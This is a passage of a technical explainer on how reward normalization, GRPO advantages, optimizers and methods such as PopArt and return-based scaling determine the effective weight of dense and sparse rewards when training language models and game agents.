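# Reward normalization and the effective weight of sparse and dense rewards

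## What are dense and sparse rewards, and how do they change a policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The system may be a robot, a game player or, in most recent work, a large language model that writes answers to problems. The score is called the *reward*. Designers often multiply two rewards by separate coefficients and add them together. One tracks the real goal closely but is zero on most attempts, while the other tracks it loosely but varies from attempt to attempt.

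A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y | x), the probability of writing y in answer to the prompt x. The *return* at some point in an attempt is the sum of all rewards from that point to the end. In robotics and games, later rewards often count for a little less, but language model training usually skips this discount. If the only reward is a mark for the finished answer, the return at every token is that mark.

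### The policy gradient

Training should raise the expected reward, which for one prompt is J = Σ π(y | x) r(y), summed over all possible responses. Nobody can carry out that sum, since there are far too many responses. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and with that substitution the gradient of J becomes an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

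∇J = average of r(y) ∇log π(y | x)

The trainer samples some attempts, scores them, and averages the gradient of each attempt's log-probability multiplied by a number based on its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the gradient as the direction in which to move the network's parameters to make the attempt more likely, and the number as a measure of how good the attempt was.

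The raw reward is a poor choice for that number. Suppose a failed attempt scores 10 and a successful one 11. Every attempt then gets a strong push upwards, and the successes get only a slightly stronger one, so the random choice of attempts can hide the useful difference. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b, an estimate of the expected score on this prompt. As long as b does not depend on the attempt, subtracting it changes the variance of the update but not its average. The baseline's contribution to the average is b Σ π ∇log π = b ∇Σπ, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Lambert notes that the variance is worse when rewards are sparse, because the scores are zeros and ones and do not cluster together.

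An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline, or how much better it did than expected. Training raises the probability of attempts with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, in proportion to the advantage's size. An attempt with zero advantage has no effect. A reward therefore changes the policy only to the extent that it changes the advantages.

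### Three senses of "sparse"

A *dense* reward differs between most attempts or steps. "Sparse" has three meanings, which are easy to run together.

A reward may be zero for almost every answer. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) sampled eight answers from a small vision-language model on each of 52,964 maths problems and kept the 21,630 that the model solved at most once. In that pool, 3.6% of the answers were correct. When training began, with four answers per problem, 85–97% of the groups contained no correct answer. (A uniform 3.6% chance on every problem would give 86%, and uneven difficulty raises the figure.) Rewards can also be rare because of the checker rather than the model. Across the full set of problems, the same outputs scored 3.5% under a rule that required a fixed answer format and 43.4% under a grader that judged meaning.

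A reward may also be sparse in time, arriving only when the attempt is over. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, define this outcome reward as zero at every token before the last, and contrast it with process rewards, which score the end of each reasoning step. A reward that is sparse in time can still be dense across attempts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a language model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal and set the reward to the number of automatic checks that the finished work passed, divided by 20. This reward can take many values, but it is given only at the final token, so within an attempt it is as sparse as a pass/fail mark.

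A reward may also be sparse because someone measures it on only a few attempts. An expert may have time to grade only one answer in fifty, or a laboratory may be able to make only a few of the molecules that a model proposes. The ungraded attempts have no score, and a trainer who fills the blanks with zeros will punish good attempts because nobody measured them. Below, "sparse" on its own means rarely non-zero.

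### Why designers add a dense reward

If every attempt at a problem scores zero, no attempt beats any other and there is nothing to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter on a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The problem asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before training, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the answer in 3.9% of 128 samples. Training on correctness alone raised this to 10.2%. Training with partial credit, for which a second language model looked for five intermediate results, raised it to 92.2%. The researchers built that dense reward by hand for this one problem and tested the model on the same problem. The result shows that accurate partial credit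 can help a model improve even when it very rarely succeeds at first, but it doesn't show how well a general-purpose progress score would work.

How well a sparse reward works depends on how often the initial model succeeds. In the experiments of *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), rewarding only success was enough for mazes, which the initial model already solved fairly often. It gave little useful signal on the puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, where initial success was close to zero.

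Yang and colleagues had the same problem with a much larger model, of 122 billion parameters. Their first run used a pass/fail reward and raised the base model's score from 43.8% to 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks. Supervised training alone had reached 49.4%. A later run started from that supervised model, used a dense reward that counted passed checks, and reached 64.0%. The dense reward may not account for all of the difference between the runs, because they also differed in their training tasks, their starting model and the preparation of the network that supplied the baseline.

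The main reason not to use the dense reward alone is that it is a stand-in and can be wrong. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) compared two kinds of scorer on 250 maths problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. A reward model (a network trained to give answers a graded score) accepted 91.7% of the correct responses at its most lenient threshold, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold reduced the share of wrong responses accepted to 18.1%, but it also reduced the share of correct responses accepted to 62.4%, below that of the checker.

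Even a carefully designed progress score can rise without the model succeeding more often. Clay and colleagues first trained a copy of their model away from the right answer to the AIME problem, then trained it with the dense reward. Its average score rose to about 0.6, but its success rate stayed at 0%. They also tested a simpler task, reproducing a film quotation exactly, with a dense reward for close spelling. A model that already knew the quotation did worse with this reward than with an all-or-nothing one, probably because a near miss received almost as much reward as the exact text.

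Whether dense or sparse rewards are easier to obtain depends on how hard the outcome is to check. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), final answers are easy to check wherever an automatic verifier exists, while scores for intermediate steps are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit. Dense rewards are easier to obtain when establishing the true outcome takes an expert or an experiment.

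The usual compromise is to use both:

r = w_dense r_dense + w_sparse r_sparse

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice to combine rewards in such a weighted sum and compute advantages from the total. Each w is a *nominal weight*, the coefficient the designer sets. A reward's *effective weight* is its actual influence on the policy update, which also depends on the reward's variance, its rarity and any normalization. The effective weight can be very different from the nominal one.

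### Learned critics and group baselines

The baseline has two main sources. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from any point in an attempt. The best known for language models is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also clips each update so that the policy cannot move far on one batch of data. In the simplest version, the advantage at a token is the final return minus the critic's prediction at that token. If an attempt ends with a score of 1, and the critic predicts 0.3 at the start and 0.8 after a decisive step, the early tokens have an advantage of 0.7 and the late ones 0.2. A critic can therefore spread credit unevenly over an attempt even though the reward arrives all at once.

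This requires a second large network, the critic, which has to predict well. Yang and colleagues tracked their critic by its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect prediction and negative when subtracting the prediction adds noise. A critic that started training together with the policy began at −33.6 and stayed below zero for 30 of the 58 steps they logged. One that they had trained in advance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. They needed a critic because they ran only one attempt per task and had no others to compare it with.

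Group-based methods compute the baseline from the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a *group* of G responses and uses their mean reward as the baseline. This saves memory because it doesn't need a critic, but every token in a response gets the same advantage, and the trainer has to generate many responses per prompt.

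### The GRPO advantage, worked once

GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. For response i with reward r_i,

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from μ.

If four responses have rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 for each wrong response and 0.5625 for the correct one, for a total of 0.75. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.1875, so σ is 0.433. Each wrong response therefore has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.577, and the correct one has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.732. The four advantages sum to zero, as they do for any group of responses.

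If all four rewards are equal, every r_i − μ is zero and so is every advantage. (Implementers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. Whether the four answers are all wrong or all right, the policy has no better answer to move towards and no worse one to move away from.

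Papers differ on whether to divide the summed squares by G or G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, and the choice changes the reported numbers. Bay and Yearick, like Wang and colleagues, divide by G, which gives the population standard deviation. The proofs in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. Liu and colleagues do not state their choice, but they report advantages of ±0.7071 for two responses with total rewards 0 and 1, which matches the sample form, since the population form would give ±1. According to *OR Else* (2026), the quality of the estimate depends partly on this convention.

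In the example above, the sample form makes σ equal to 0.5 and the advantages −0.5 and 1.5. In general, it divides every advantage by √(G/(G − 1)), which is 1.41 for two responses, 1.15 for four and 1.03 for sixteen. With a fixed group size, this factor is the same for every prompt, so it works like a slightly lower learning rate and does not change the balance between rewards. The calculations here use the population form.

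### A running example

Suppose a language model is learning to solve hard competition problems, with four responses sampled per problem. The sparse reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the model is right about once in 20 attempts. The dense reward measures partial progress. An automatic judge looks for five intermediate results, and the reward is the share it finds. The designer cares about correct answers and wants partial progress to have only a small influence, so the nominal weights are w_sparse = 1 and w_dense = 0.1.

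At a success rate of 5%, a group of four contains no correct answer 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Here is one of the luckier groups:

| Response | Partial progress | Correct | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | 1.06 |

Response C completed more of the expected route than D but got the last step wrong. D reached the right answer by a route that the judge only partly recognised. The two rewards therefore rank the responses differently, and D has the highest total in this group. A correct answer is nominally worth ten times as much as a perfect progress score.

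## Why does a coefficient of 0.1 not give a tenth of the influence?

A coefficient multiplies a reward's values, but only the differences between those values change the policy. If the dense reward varies a lot between responses and the sparse one rarely does, the dense reward can have more influence even with a coefficient of 0.1.

### The gradient as a covariance

For one prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y | x). Statisticians call the second factor the *score*, written S here, though it has nothing to do with the marks a response receives. It holds one number for each parameter of the network: how fast the response's log-probability changes as that parameter rises. The score averages zero over responses, as in the argument for the baseline. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance, so

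∇J = Cov(r, S)

The expected gradient for a parameter is therefore nonzero only if the responses it makes more likely tend to earn more, or less, than the others. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that adding a constant to the reward leaves this covariance unchanged. If every response earns a formatting bonus of 100, the bonus contributes nothing to the expected gradient, whatever its coefficient.

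Covariances add up, so for a weighted sum of rewards the gradient is Σ w_k Cov(r_k, S). Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Seg*, split each covariance into a correlation and two standard deviations. They added their rewards without coefficients, but a coefficient simply multiplies its term:

w_k Cov(r_k, S) = w_k × σ_k × ρ_k × σ_S

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k, σ_S is the standard deviation of the score for a given parameter, and ρ_k is the correlation between the reward and the score. GRPO then divides each reward's contribution by the standard deviation of the total reward. This divisor is the same for every reward on a given prompt, so it does not change the ratio of their contributions on that prompt.

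The *effective weight* of a reward is the size of the term that the reward adds to the update, including any factor from normalization. Measuring ρ_k requires gradients, but σ_k can be computed from logged rewards alone, so w_k σ_k is a convenient working estimate of the effective weight. Sun and colleagues note that this estimate ranks rewards correctly when their correlations with the score are similar.

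Their own experiment is weak evidence for the mechanism, which the algebra supports better. They trained a vision-language model to locate objects in images and replaced its pass/fail rewards with a raw sum of continuous ones. Scores rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points on three easier benchmarks and fell from 65.5 to 64.7 on a harder one. They attribute the fall to high-variance rewards dominating the sum, but switching from binary to continuous rewards changed more than the variances.

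### A worked example

Suppose a dense reward has a coefficient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2. The sparse reward has a coefficient of 1 and equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model answers correctly on 1% of its attempts at the prompt. A pass/fail reward with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), a formula that *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) uses in its analysis of GRPO. The sparse reward's standard deviation is therefore √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995.

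| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.0995 |
| Coefficient × standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.0995 |
| Variance in the total reward | 0.0400 | 0.0099 |
| Share of the variance | 80% | 20% |

Measured by w_k σ_k, the dense reward has twice the sparse reward's influence, even though its coefficient is a tenth as large. To get the intended tenth of the influence, the designer would have to lower the dense reward's coefficient to about 0.005.

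The 80% assumes that the two rewards are uncorrelated. Otherwise the variance of the total has a third term:

Var(total) = w_dense² σ_dense² + w_sparse² σ_sparse² + 2 w_dense w_sparse Cov(r_dense, r_sparse)

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives this formula for an accuracy reward and a diversity reward, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives it for any number of rewards. Suppose the correlation in the example is 0.2, so correct answers average about two standard deviations higher on the dense reward. If we split the shared term equally between the two rewards, the dense reward's share falls from 80% to 76%.

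People who build rankings have the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. A component's stated importance often differed greatly from its measured effect on the total. Because the components were correlated, there was often no set of non-negative weights that could produce the stated importance. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) adds that standardizing the components first does not fully solve the problem, because a component that correlates more strongly with the others still contributes more of the variance.

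A reward's influence depends on its variance among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model always solves 1% of its problems and never solves the rest. The sparse reward has a standard deviation of 0.0995 across the whole dataset, but it is constant on each problem and so contributes nothing. Measuring σ over a whole batch will therefore overestimate the influence of any reward that mostly separates easy prompts from hard ones.

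A coefficient of 0.1 does sometimes give about a tenth of the influence. In the running example of the competition problems, the model succeeds 5% of the time, so the sparse reward's standard deviation is 0.218. The partial-progress scores in the group shown earlier have a standard deviation of 0.224. If that is typical, the dense reward's effective weight over many responses is about a tenth of the sparse reward's, as the designer intended. This is a coincidence that lasts only while the success rate stays near 5%.

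### Five measures of influence

A policy simple enough to work out by hand shows how much the possible measures can differ. Suppose each response depends on two independent choices, each with its own parameter. The model picks the right method 1% of the time, and this choice alone determines whether the answer is correct. It picks a detailed style half the time, and the dense reward is 4 for a detailed response and 0 for a terse one. The sparse and dense rewards have the same standard deviations as before, 0.0995 and 2.

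If each parameter is the log-odds of its choice, the choice's probability p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as the parameter increases. The gradient is 1 × 1 × 0.0099 = 0.0099 for the method and 0.1 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.1 for the style.

| Measure | Dense | Sparse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient × standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.0995 | 2 |
| Share of variance | 80% | 20% | 4 |
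| Correlation with the advantage | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Size of expected gradient | 0.1 | 0.0099 | 10 |

The share of variance makes the gap look larger than w_k σ_k does because it squares it. The correlation with the advantage, for which *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives a general formula, agrees with w_k σ_k as long as the rewards are uncorrelated. (Advantage energy, the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch, also measures spread.)

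The gradient ratio is larger because σ_S differs between the two parameters. The model rarely picks the right method, so the score for that choice also varies little. Sun and colleagues drop σ_S from the comparison because it is common to all rewards. That is correct for any single parameter, but two rewards that depend on different parameters can have very different gradients even when w_k σ_k is the same.

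None of the measures based on spread can tell useful variation from noise. Suppose an unreliable judge adds random marks to each response. The marks increase the variance of the reward and its correlation with the advantage, but they are independent of what the model wrote, so their covariance with the score is zero. They add noise to the gradient and no direction. From the variance formula that Han and Hu derive, the noise they add in a group of G responses has variance

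w² σ² × (average squared size of the score) / (G − 1)

The style reward is noise of this kind for the method parameter, because the choices of style and method are independent. With four responses, this noise has a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.0099 / 3) = 0.0115, slightly more than the 0.0099 that the correctness reward contributes on average. Averaging over 100 similar prompts reduces the standard deviation to a tenth of its value. The dense style reward therefore slows the learning of the right method without biasing it.

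Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, found the same gap between size and direction in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their dense reward split each solution into six segments and credited each segment with how much it changed the chance of success, estimated by sampling continuations. One control shuffled these credits within each solution, which kept the values but broke their link to the segments. Another used a reward based on how far the model's probabilities had moved from those of a reference model.

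They then looked at the part of each update that no reweighting of whole solutions could have produced, which made up 86–95% of the update's norm for all three rewards. They measured the cosine between this part and an independent estimate of the gradient of accuracy. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. The cosine was 0.84 for the genuine reward and about zero for both controls. The three rewards would have looked roughly equal by gradient norm alone.

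The most direct test of a reward's influence is to train again without it. Even a well-aligned gradient does not determine the result. When Singh and colleagues added the genuine reward with coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, accuracy stayed within three points of training on correctness alone for the same number of steps. With a coefficient of 5, it was 12.4 points lower, although the reward's update still pointed almost exactly along the reference gradient. With a different training recipe, the same kind of reward raised accuracy by 1.5 points at an equal number of updates. Retraining without the reward measures what a designer cares about, but it requires several complete training runs, and the result holds only for the recipe tested.

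A larger coefficient can even come with a worse result on the quality it favours. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams, with separate rewards for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.926 on syntax with equal weights, but 0.662 when syntax had 60% of the weight. Qwen 2.5 14B hardly changed, scoring 0.888 and 0.881 respectively.

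The Llama result may be due more to unstable training than to the weights. Two runs with mathematically identical rewards scored 0.869 and 0.926. Another run with equal weights, which skipped the initial supervised training, ended at 0.664, almost the same low score. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the sampled diagrams differed too little in syntax to give a useful signal. This would fit the covariance formula, but they did not test the explanation separately.

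### What Adam and gradient clipping change

Training code usually passes the gradient through an optimizer before changing the parameters. The most common one for language models is Adam, along with its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam tracks a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and takes a step proportional to

m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, m grows by a factor of 10 and v by a factor of 100. The square root brings the second factor back to 10, so the step is almost unchanged.

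*Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) checked this in reinforcement learning by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems in two runs whose settings differed only in a constant factor on the advantages. The median gradient norm differed by a factor of 7.6, but the learning curves were indistinguishable, and accuracy over the last ten evaluations averaged 0.664 and 0.655. The cancellation is only approximate, because ε, weight decay and gradient clipping depend on absolute scale.

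The coefficient of an individual reward does not cancel in this way. Adam divides the gradient of a shared parameter by √v after the two terms have been added as w_dense g_dense + w_sparse g_sparse, so the division scales both terms equally. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested the equivalent claim in forecasting. They trained a small network on three artificial data sources whose scales gave their gradients relative weights of 1, 10 and 100. With plain gradient descent, the network learned the largest source about 50 times faster than the smallest. With Adam, the gap shrank to about 10 times, but the order stayed the same. The order also stayed the same when they rescaled every gradient to the same norm. When they removed the scale factors from the loss, the network learned all three sources at the same pace. This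 was supervised learning, but there too the gradients were added before the optimizer rescaled them.

The gap shrank partly because Adam uses a different divisor for each parameter. In the hand-worked example, the method and the style have separate parameters, so without noise Adam would move both at the same speed and the tenfold difference would disappear. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) derives that in networks with several tasks, the task weights cancel in the parts that serve a single task but not in the parts that all tasks share. A language model uses largely the same parameters to earn all its rewards, so most of the imbalance should remain.

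Even on shared parameters, Adam preserves the ratio only within each parameter. If the dense reward acts mainly on parameters with a small v, its share of the whole step is larger than its share of the gradient. *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) analyses this effect in networks that solve physical equations, and finds that the shared average of squared gradients changes the tasks' contributions from step to step.

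Gradient clipping caps the norm of the gradient. If the cap is 1 and a batch produces a gradient of norm 4, the trainer divides the whole gradient by 4, which preserves the ratio between the rewards' contributions within that batch but can change it across batches. Suppose one batch has no correct answers and produces a gradient of norm 0.5, all from the dense reward, while the next has a rare correct answer and produces a gradient of norm 4. Clipping leaves the first gradient unchanged and divides the second by 4, so the sparse reward loses influence relative to the dense reward across the two batches.

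These complications affect where a designer should correct the scale. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, note that rescaling rewards, errors, losses or gradients often has the same effect under plain gradient descent, but not with adaptive optimizers or clipping. They prefer to rescale the errors, which is the earliest point where rescaling doesn't change the scale of the network's predicted returns.

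### Why the ratio drifts

No fixed coefficient can hold the ratio steady, because the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward depends on how often the model succeeds. If the dense reward keeps its coefficient of 0.1 and its standard deviation of 2, and the two rewards stay uncorrelated, the balance changes as follows:

| Success rate | Sparse reward's standard deviation | Dense ÷ sparse, by w_k σ_k | Dense share of variance |
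|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 6.3 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.099 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 5% | 0.218 | 0.9 | 46% |
| 20% | 0.400 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.4 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.300 | 0.7 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.099 | 2.0 | 80% |

The dense reward's influence never falls to the tenth that its coefficient suggests. It comes closest when the model succeeds half of the time and rises again at higher success rates, because a sparse reward that almost every response earns separates responses as poorly as one that almost none earns. A batch usually contains prompts from several rows of this table, so the same two coefficients balance the rewards differently across prompts in a single update.

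The dense reward's spread changes too. If the model learns to write detailed responses 99% of the time, the standard deviation of the style reward falls from 2 to 0.4, and its weighted contribution from 0.2 to 0.04. Outside language models, the changes can be much larger. Schaul and colleagues found that the size of the training loss could differ by ten orders of magnitude across 57 Atari games, and could rise or fall substantially within a single game as the agent learned.

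## How do PopArt and related methods adapt to the scale of rewards?

Researchers training agents to play video games faced badly scaled rewards years before anyone applied reinforcement learning to language models. Their main remedy was to estimate the scale of the returns during training and divide by it. Such methods are still used where a critic supplies the baseline.

### Reward clipping

The Atari 2600 games that became a standard benchmark award points on very different scales. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent from 2015, learned to play many of them with the same training settings. To make this possible, its designers used clipping, which counts any reward above 1 as 1 and any reward below −1 as −1.

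*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping rewards changes the agent's goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet, but after clipping both are worth 1. The agent therefore learns to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size.

Clipping rewards is a good heuristic in many Atari games. In Time Pilot, an agent trained on the real scores learned to shoot down a mothership quickly and move to the next level, which earns many points. An agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. However, Schaul and colleagues name Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

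Clipping also does not account for how often rewards arrive. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) note in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that the size of a return depends on the frequency of rewards as well as their size. A game that gives one point every second produces much larger returns than one that gives one point every minute, and clipping leaves the returns in both games unchanged.

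### PopArt, step by step

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as a replacement for clipping. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The critic learns from targets Y, which are estimates of the return. PopArt keeps a running mean m of these targets and a running mean q of their squares, and updates both with every new target:

m' = (1 − β) m + β Y

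q' = (1 − β) q + β Y²

s' = √(q' − m'²)

The constant β sets how quickly old targets lose their influence, and s is the running standard deviation. The critic's network learns to predict the normalized target (Y − m)/s, which has a similar size in every game. To get a prediction in real points, the trainer multiplies the network's output by s and adds m:

v = s (W h + b) + m

Here h holds the features that the lower layers compute, and W and b are the weights and bias of the last layer.

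This creates a problem. Each time m and s change, the prediction for every state changes too, including states that the new target has nothing to do with. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment:

W' = (s / s') W

b' = (s b + m − m') / s'

Suppose the mean m is 10, the standard deviation s is 5, and the last layer has a single feature with W = 3 and b = 1. A target of 20 arrives, and β is 0.2 (far larger than in practice, to make the change visible). The new mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. The old mean square was 5² + 10² = 125, so the new one is 0.8 × 125 + 0.2 × 400 = 180, and s' = √(180 − 12²) = 6. The corrected last layer has W' = (5/6) × 3 = 2.5 and b' = (5 + 10 − 12)/6 = 0.5.

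| | State with h = 0.2 | State with h = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old statistics, old last layer | 5 × 1.6 + 10 = 18 | 5 × (−0.2) + 10 = 9 |
| New statistics, old last layer | 6 × 1.6 + 12 = 21.6 | 6 × (−0.2) + 12 = 10.8 |
| New statistics, corrected last layer | 6 × 1.0 + 12 = 18 | 6 × (−0.5) + 12 = 9 |

The correction keeps both predictions unchanged, when they would otherwise have wrongly risen by 20%. It preserves the predictions for any state because the two formulas do not depend on h.

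The critic takes a gradient step only after these updates, towards a normalized target of (20 − 12)/6 = 1.33. Updating the statistics first protects the network from sudden large rewards. If the target had been 1,010, the old statistics would have normalized it to 200 and the updated ones to 2.0. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalized target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, which is 2 for β = 0.2 and about 100 for β = 0.0001.

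"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" tests PopArt with and without its last-layer correction, which keeps the network's outputs unchanged when the normalization changes. The test is an artificial problem that resembles a rare, large reward. A small network had to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into their values, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to remain stable on the rare examples, so it learned the ordinary ones very slowly. Normalizing without the correction allowed steps ten times as large, but each rare example disrupted the predictions for small numbers. The full method could use the same large steps and performed much better.

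Large targets do the most damage in the lower layers. If the targets double, the critic's errors double, and so do the last-layer weights that carry those errors backwards, so the updates to the lower layers become four times as large. Under plain gradient descent, PopArt is equivalent to leaving the targets unnormalized and dividing the lower layers' updates by s². This matters for mixed rewards because different objectives usually share the lower layers.

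Van Hasselt and colleagues compared PopArt with clipping on 57 Atari games, using an improved version of DQN. With PopArt, the typical gradient norms for 95% of the games lay within two orders of magnitude, compared with almost four with clipping and more than six with neither. PopArt scored at least as well as clipping in 32 of the games. The median difference in score was +0.4% and the mean was +34%, because a few games improved greatly while others got worse. PopArt can therefore replace clipping without a general loss of performance, which was its purpose, but learning from unclipped rewards does not always give better results.

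### From the critic to the policy

DQN has no separate policy network, because it picks the action with the highest predicted value. Hessel and colleagues extended PopArt to actor-critic training, where the normalization also changes the size of the policy's updates. They replaced the usual advantage, G − v for a return G, with

(G − m)/s − (W h + b) = (G − v)/s

The mean appears in both the target and the prediction, so it cancels, leaving the ordinary advantage divided by s. In the worked example, a return of 20 in the state with a predicted value of 18 gives an advantage of 2, which becomes 2/6 = 0.33.

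PopArt was used to train a single agent on all 57 Atari games at once. One policy network played every game and received no label identifying the game. The critic had one output per game, each with its own m and s. The running mean m rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. Without normalization, a game with returns a hundred times larger than another's would have produced policy updates about a hundred times larger.

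The baseline was IMPALA, an actor-critic system for training on many tasks in parallel. The Atari scores below are medians across games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The researchers also tested both agents on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. The score there is the mean across tasks, with each task capped at 100%.

| | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
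|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, real rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DeepMind Lab, training tasks | 60.6% | 73.5% |

The extra critic outputs do not explain the gain, because IMPALA did slightly worse than the original when Hessel and colleagues gave it one output per game but no normalization. Normalization also improved performance when rewards were already clipped to between −1 and 1, so much of the remaining imbalance must have come from how often the games gave rewards and how well the agent played them.

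This is strong evidence that scale differences can stop a shared network from learning some of its objectives. But each Atari attempt belongs to one game, so dividing by that game's s changes the game's influence relative to the others. When a designer adds a dense and a sparse reward on the same attempt and trains one critic on the sum, PopArt uses a single s for the total, so the ratio between the two rewards doesn't change.

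### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues looked for a simpler method with nothing to tune. They divide the critic's error by a scale that they compute from rewards and returns alone:

scale² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × average of G²

R is the reward at a single step, G is the return from that step, and γ is the discount factor. Even if the designer sets a constant discount, γ varies because it drops to zero at the last step of an episode. Schaul and colleagues derived the formula as an approximation to the variance of the critic's errors early in training, when the critic has learned little. The first term accounts for uncertainty about the reward, and the second for uncertainty about when the episode will end, which matters more when returns are large.

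If each attempt lasts ten steps and γ is 1 until the last step, where it is 0, then Var(γ) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If 5% of attempts earn a reward of 1 at the last step, the reward is 1 on 0.5% of all steps and Var(R) is 0.0050. The average squared return is 0.05, so the second term is 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045 and the scale is √0.0095 ≈ 0.097. If every step instead gives a reward of 0.1, the variance of the reward is zero, so the reward can't be divided by its standard deviation. But the average squared return is 0.385, which gives a scale of 0.19.

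Unlike PopArt, which rescales targets, the method rescales errors, so the critic's last layer needs no correction. It also computes its statistics from all the data since the start of training, while PopArt gives more weight to recent data.

The long memory helps when there are outliers. The score counter in Asterix resets to zero at a million points, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. In Schaul and colleagues' runs, PopArt's scale jumped after such events and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling remained stable. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PopArt, because the experiments used default values for its settings and capped its scale at 1,000, so a target of −1,000,000 would still have been about −1,000 after normalization. Without the cap, the bound for their β of 0.001 would have kept the normalized target above −32. A long memory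 can also make the scale lag behind when the agent starts to earn much larger or smaller rewards. *K-Score* (2026) makes a related criticism of running means and standard deviations and proposes estimating the learning signal with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

With one value output, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to the average Atari score, which Schaul and colleagues attribute mainly to Adam. They then gave the critic ten outputs, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards. Without scaling, the ten-output agent did about as well as the one-output agent, but scaling improved it greatly. PopArt came close to return-based scaling on most measures but had a far lower median. These results come from one run per game, but they fit the earlier point that Adam leaves most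 of the imbalance between objectives that share parameters uncorrected.

### One critic or one per reward

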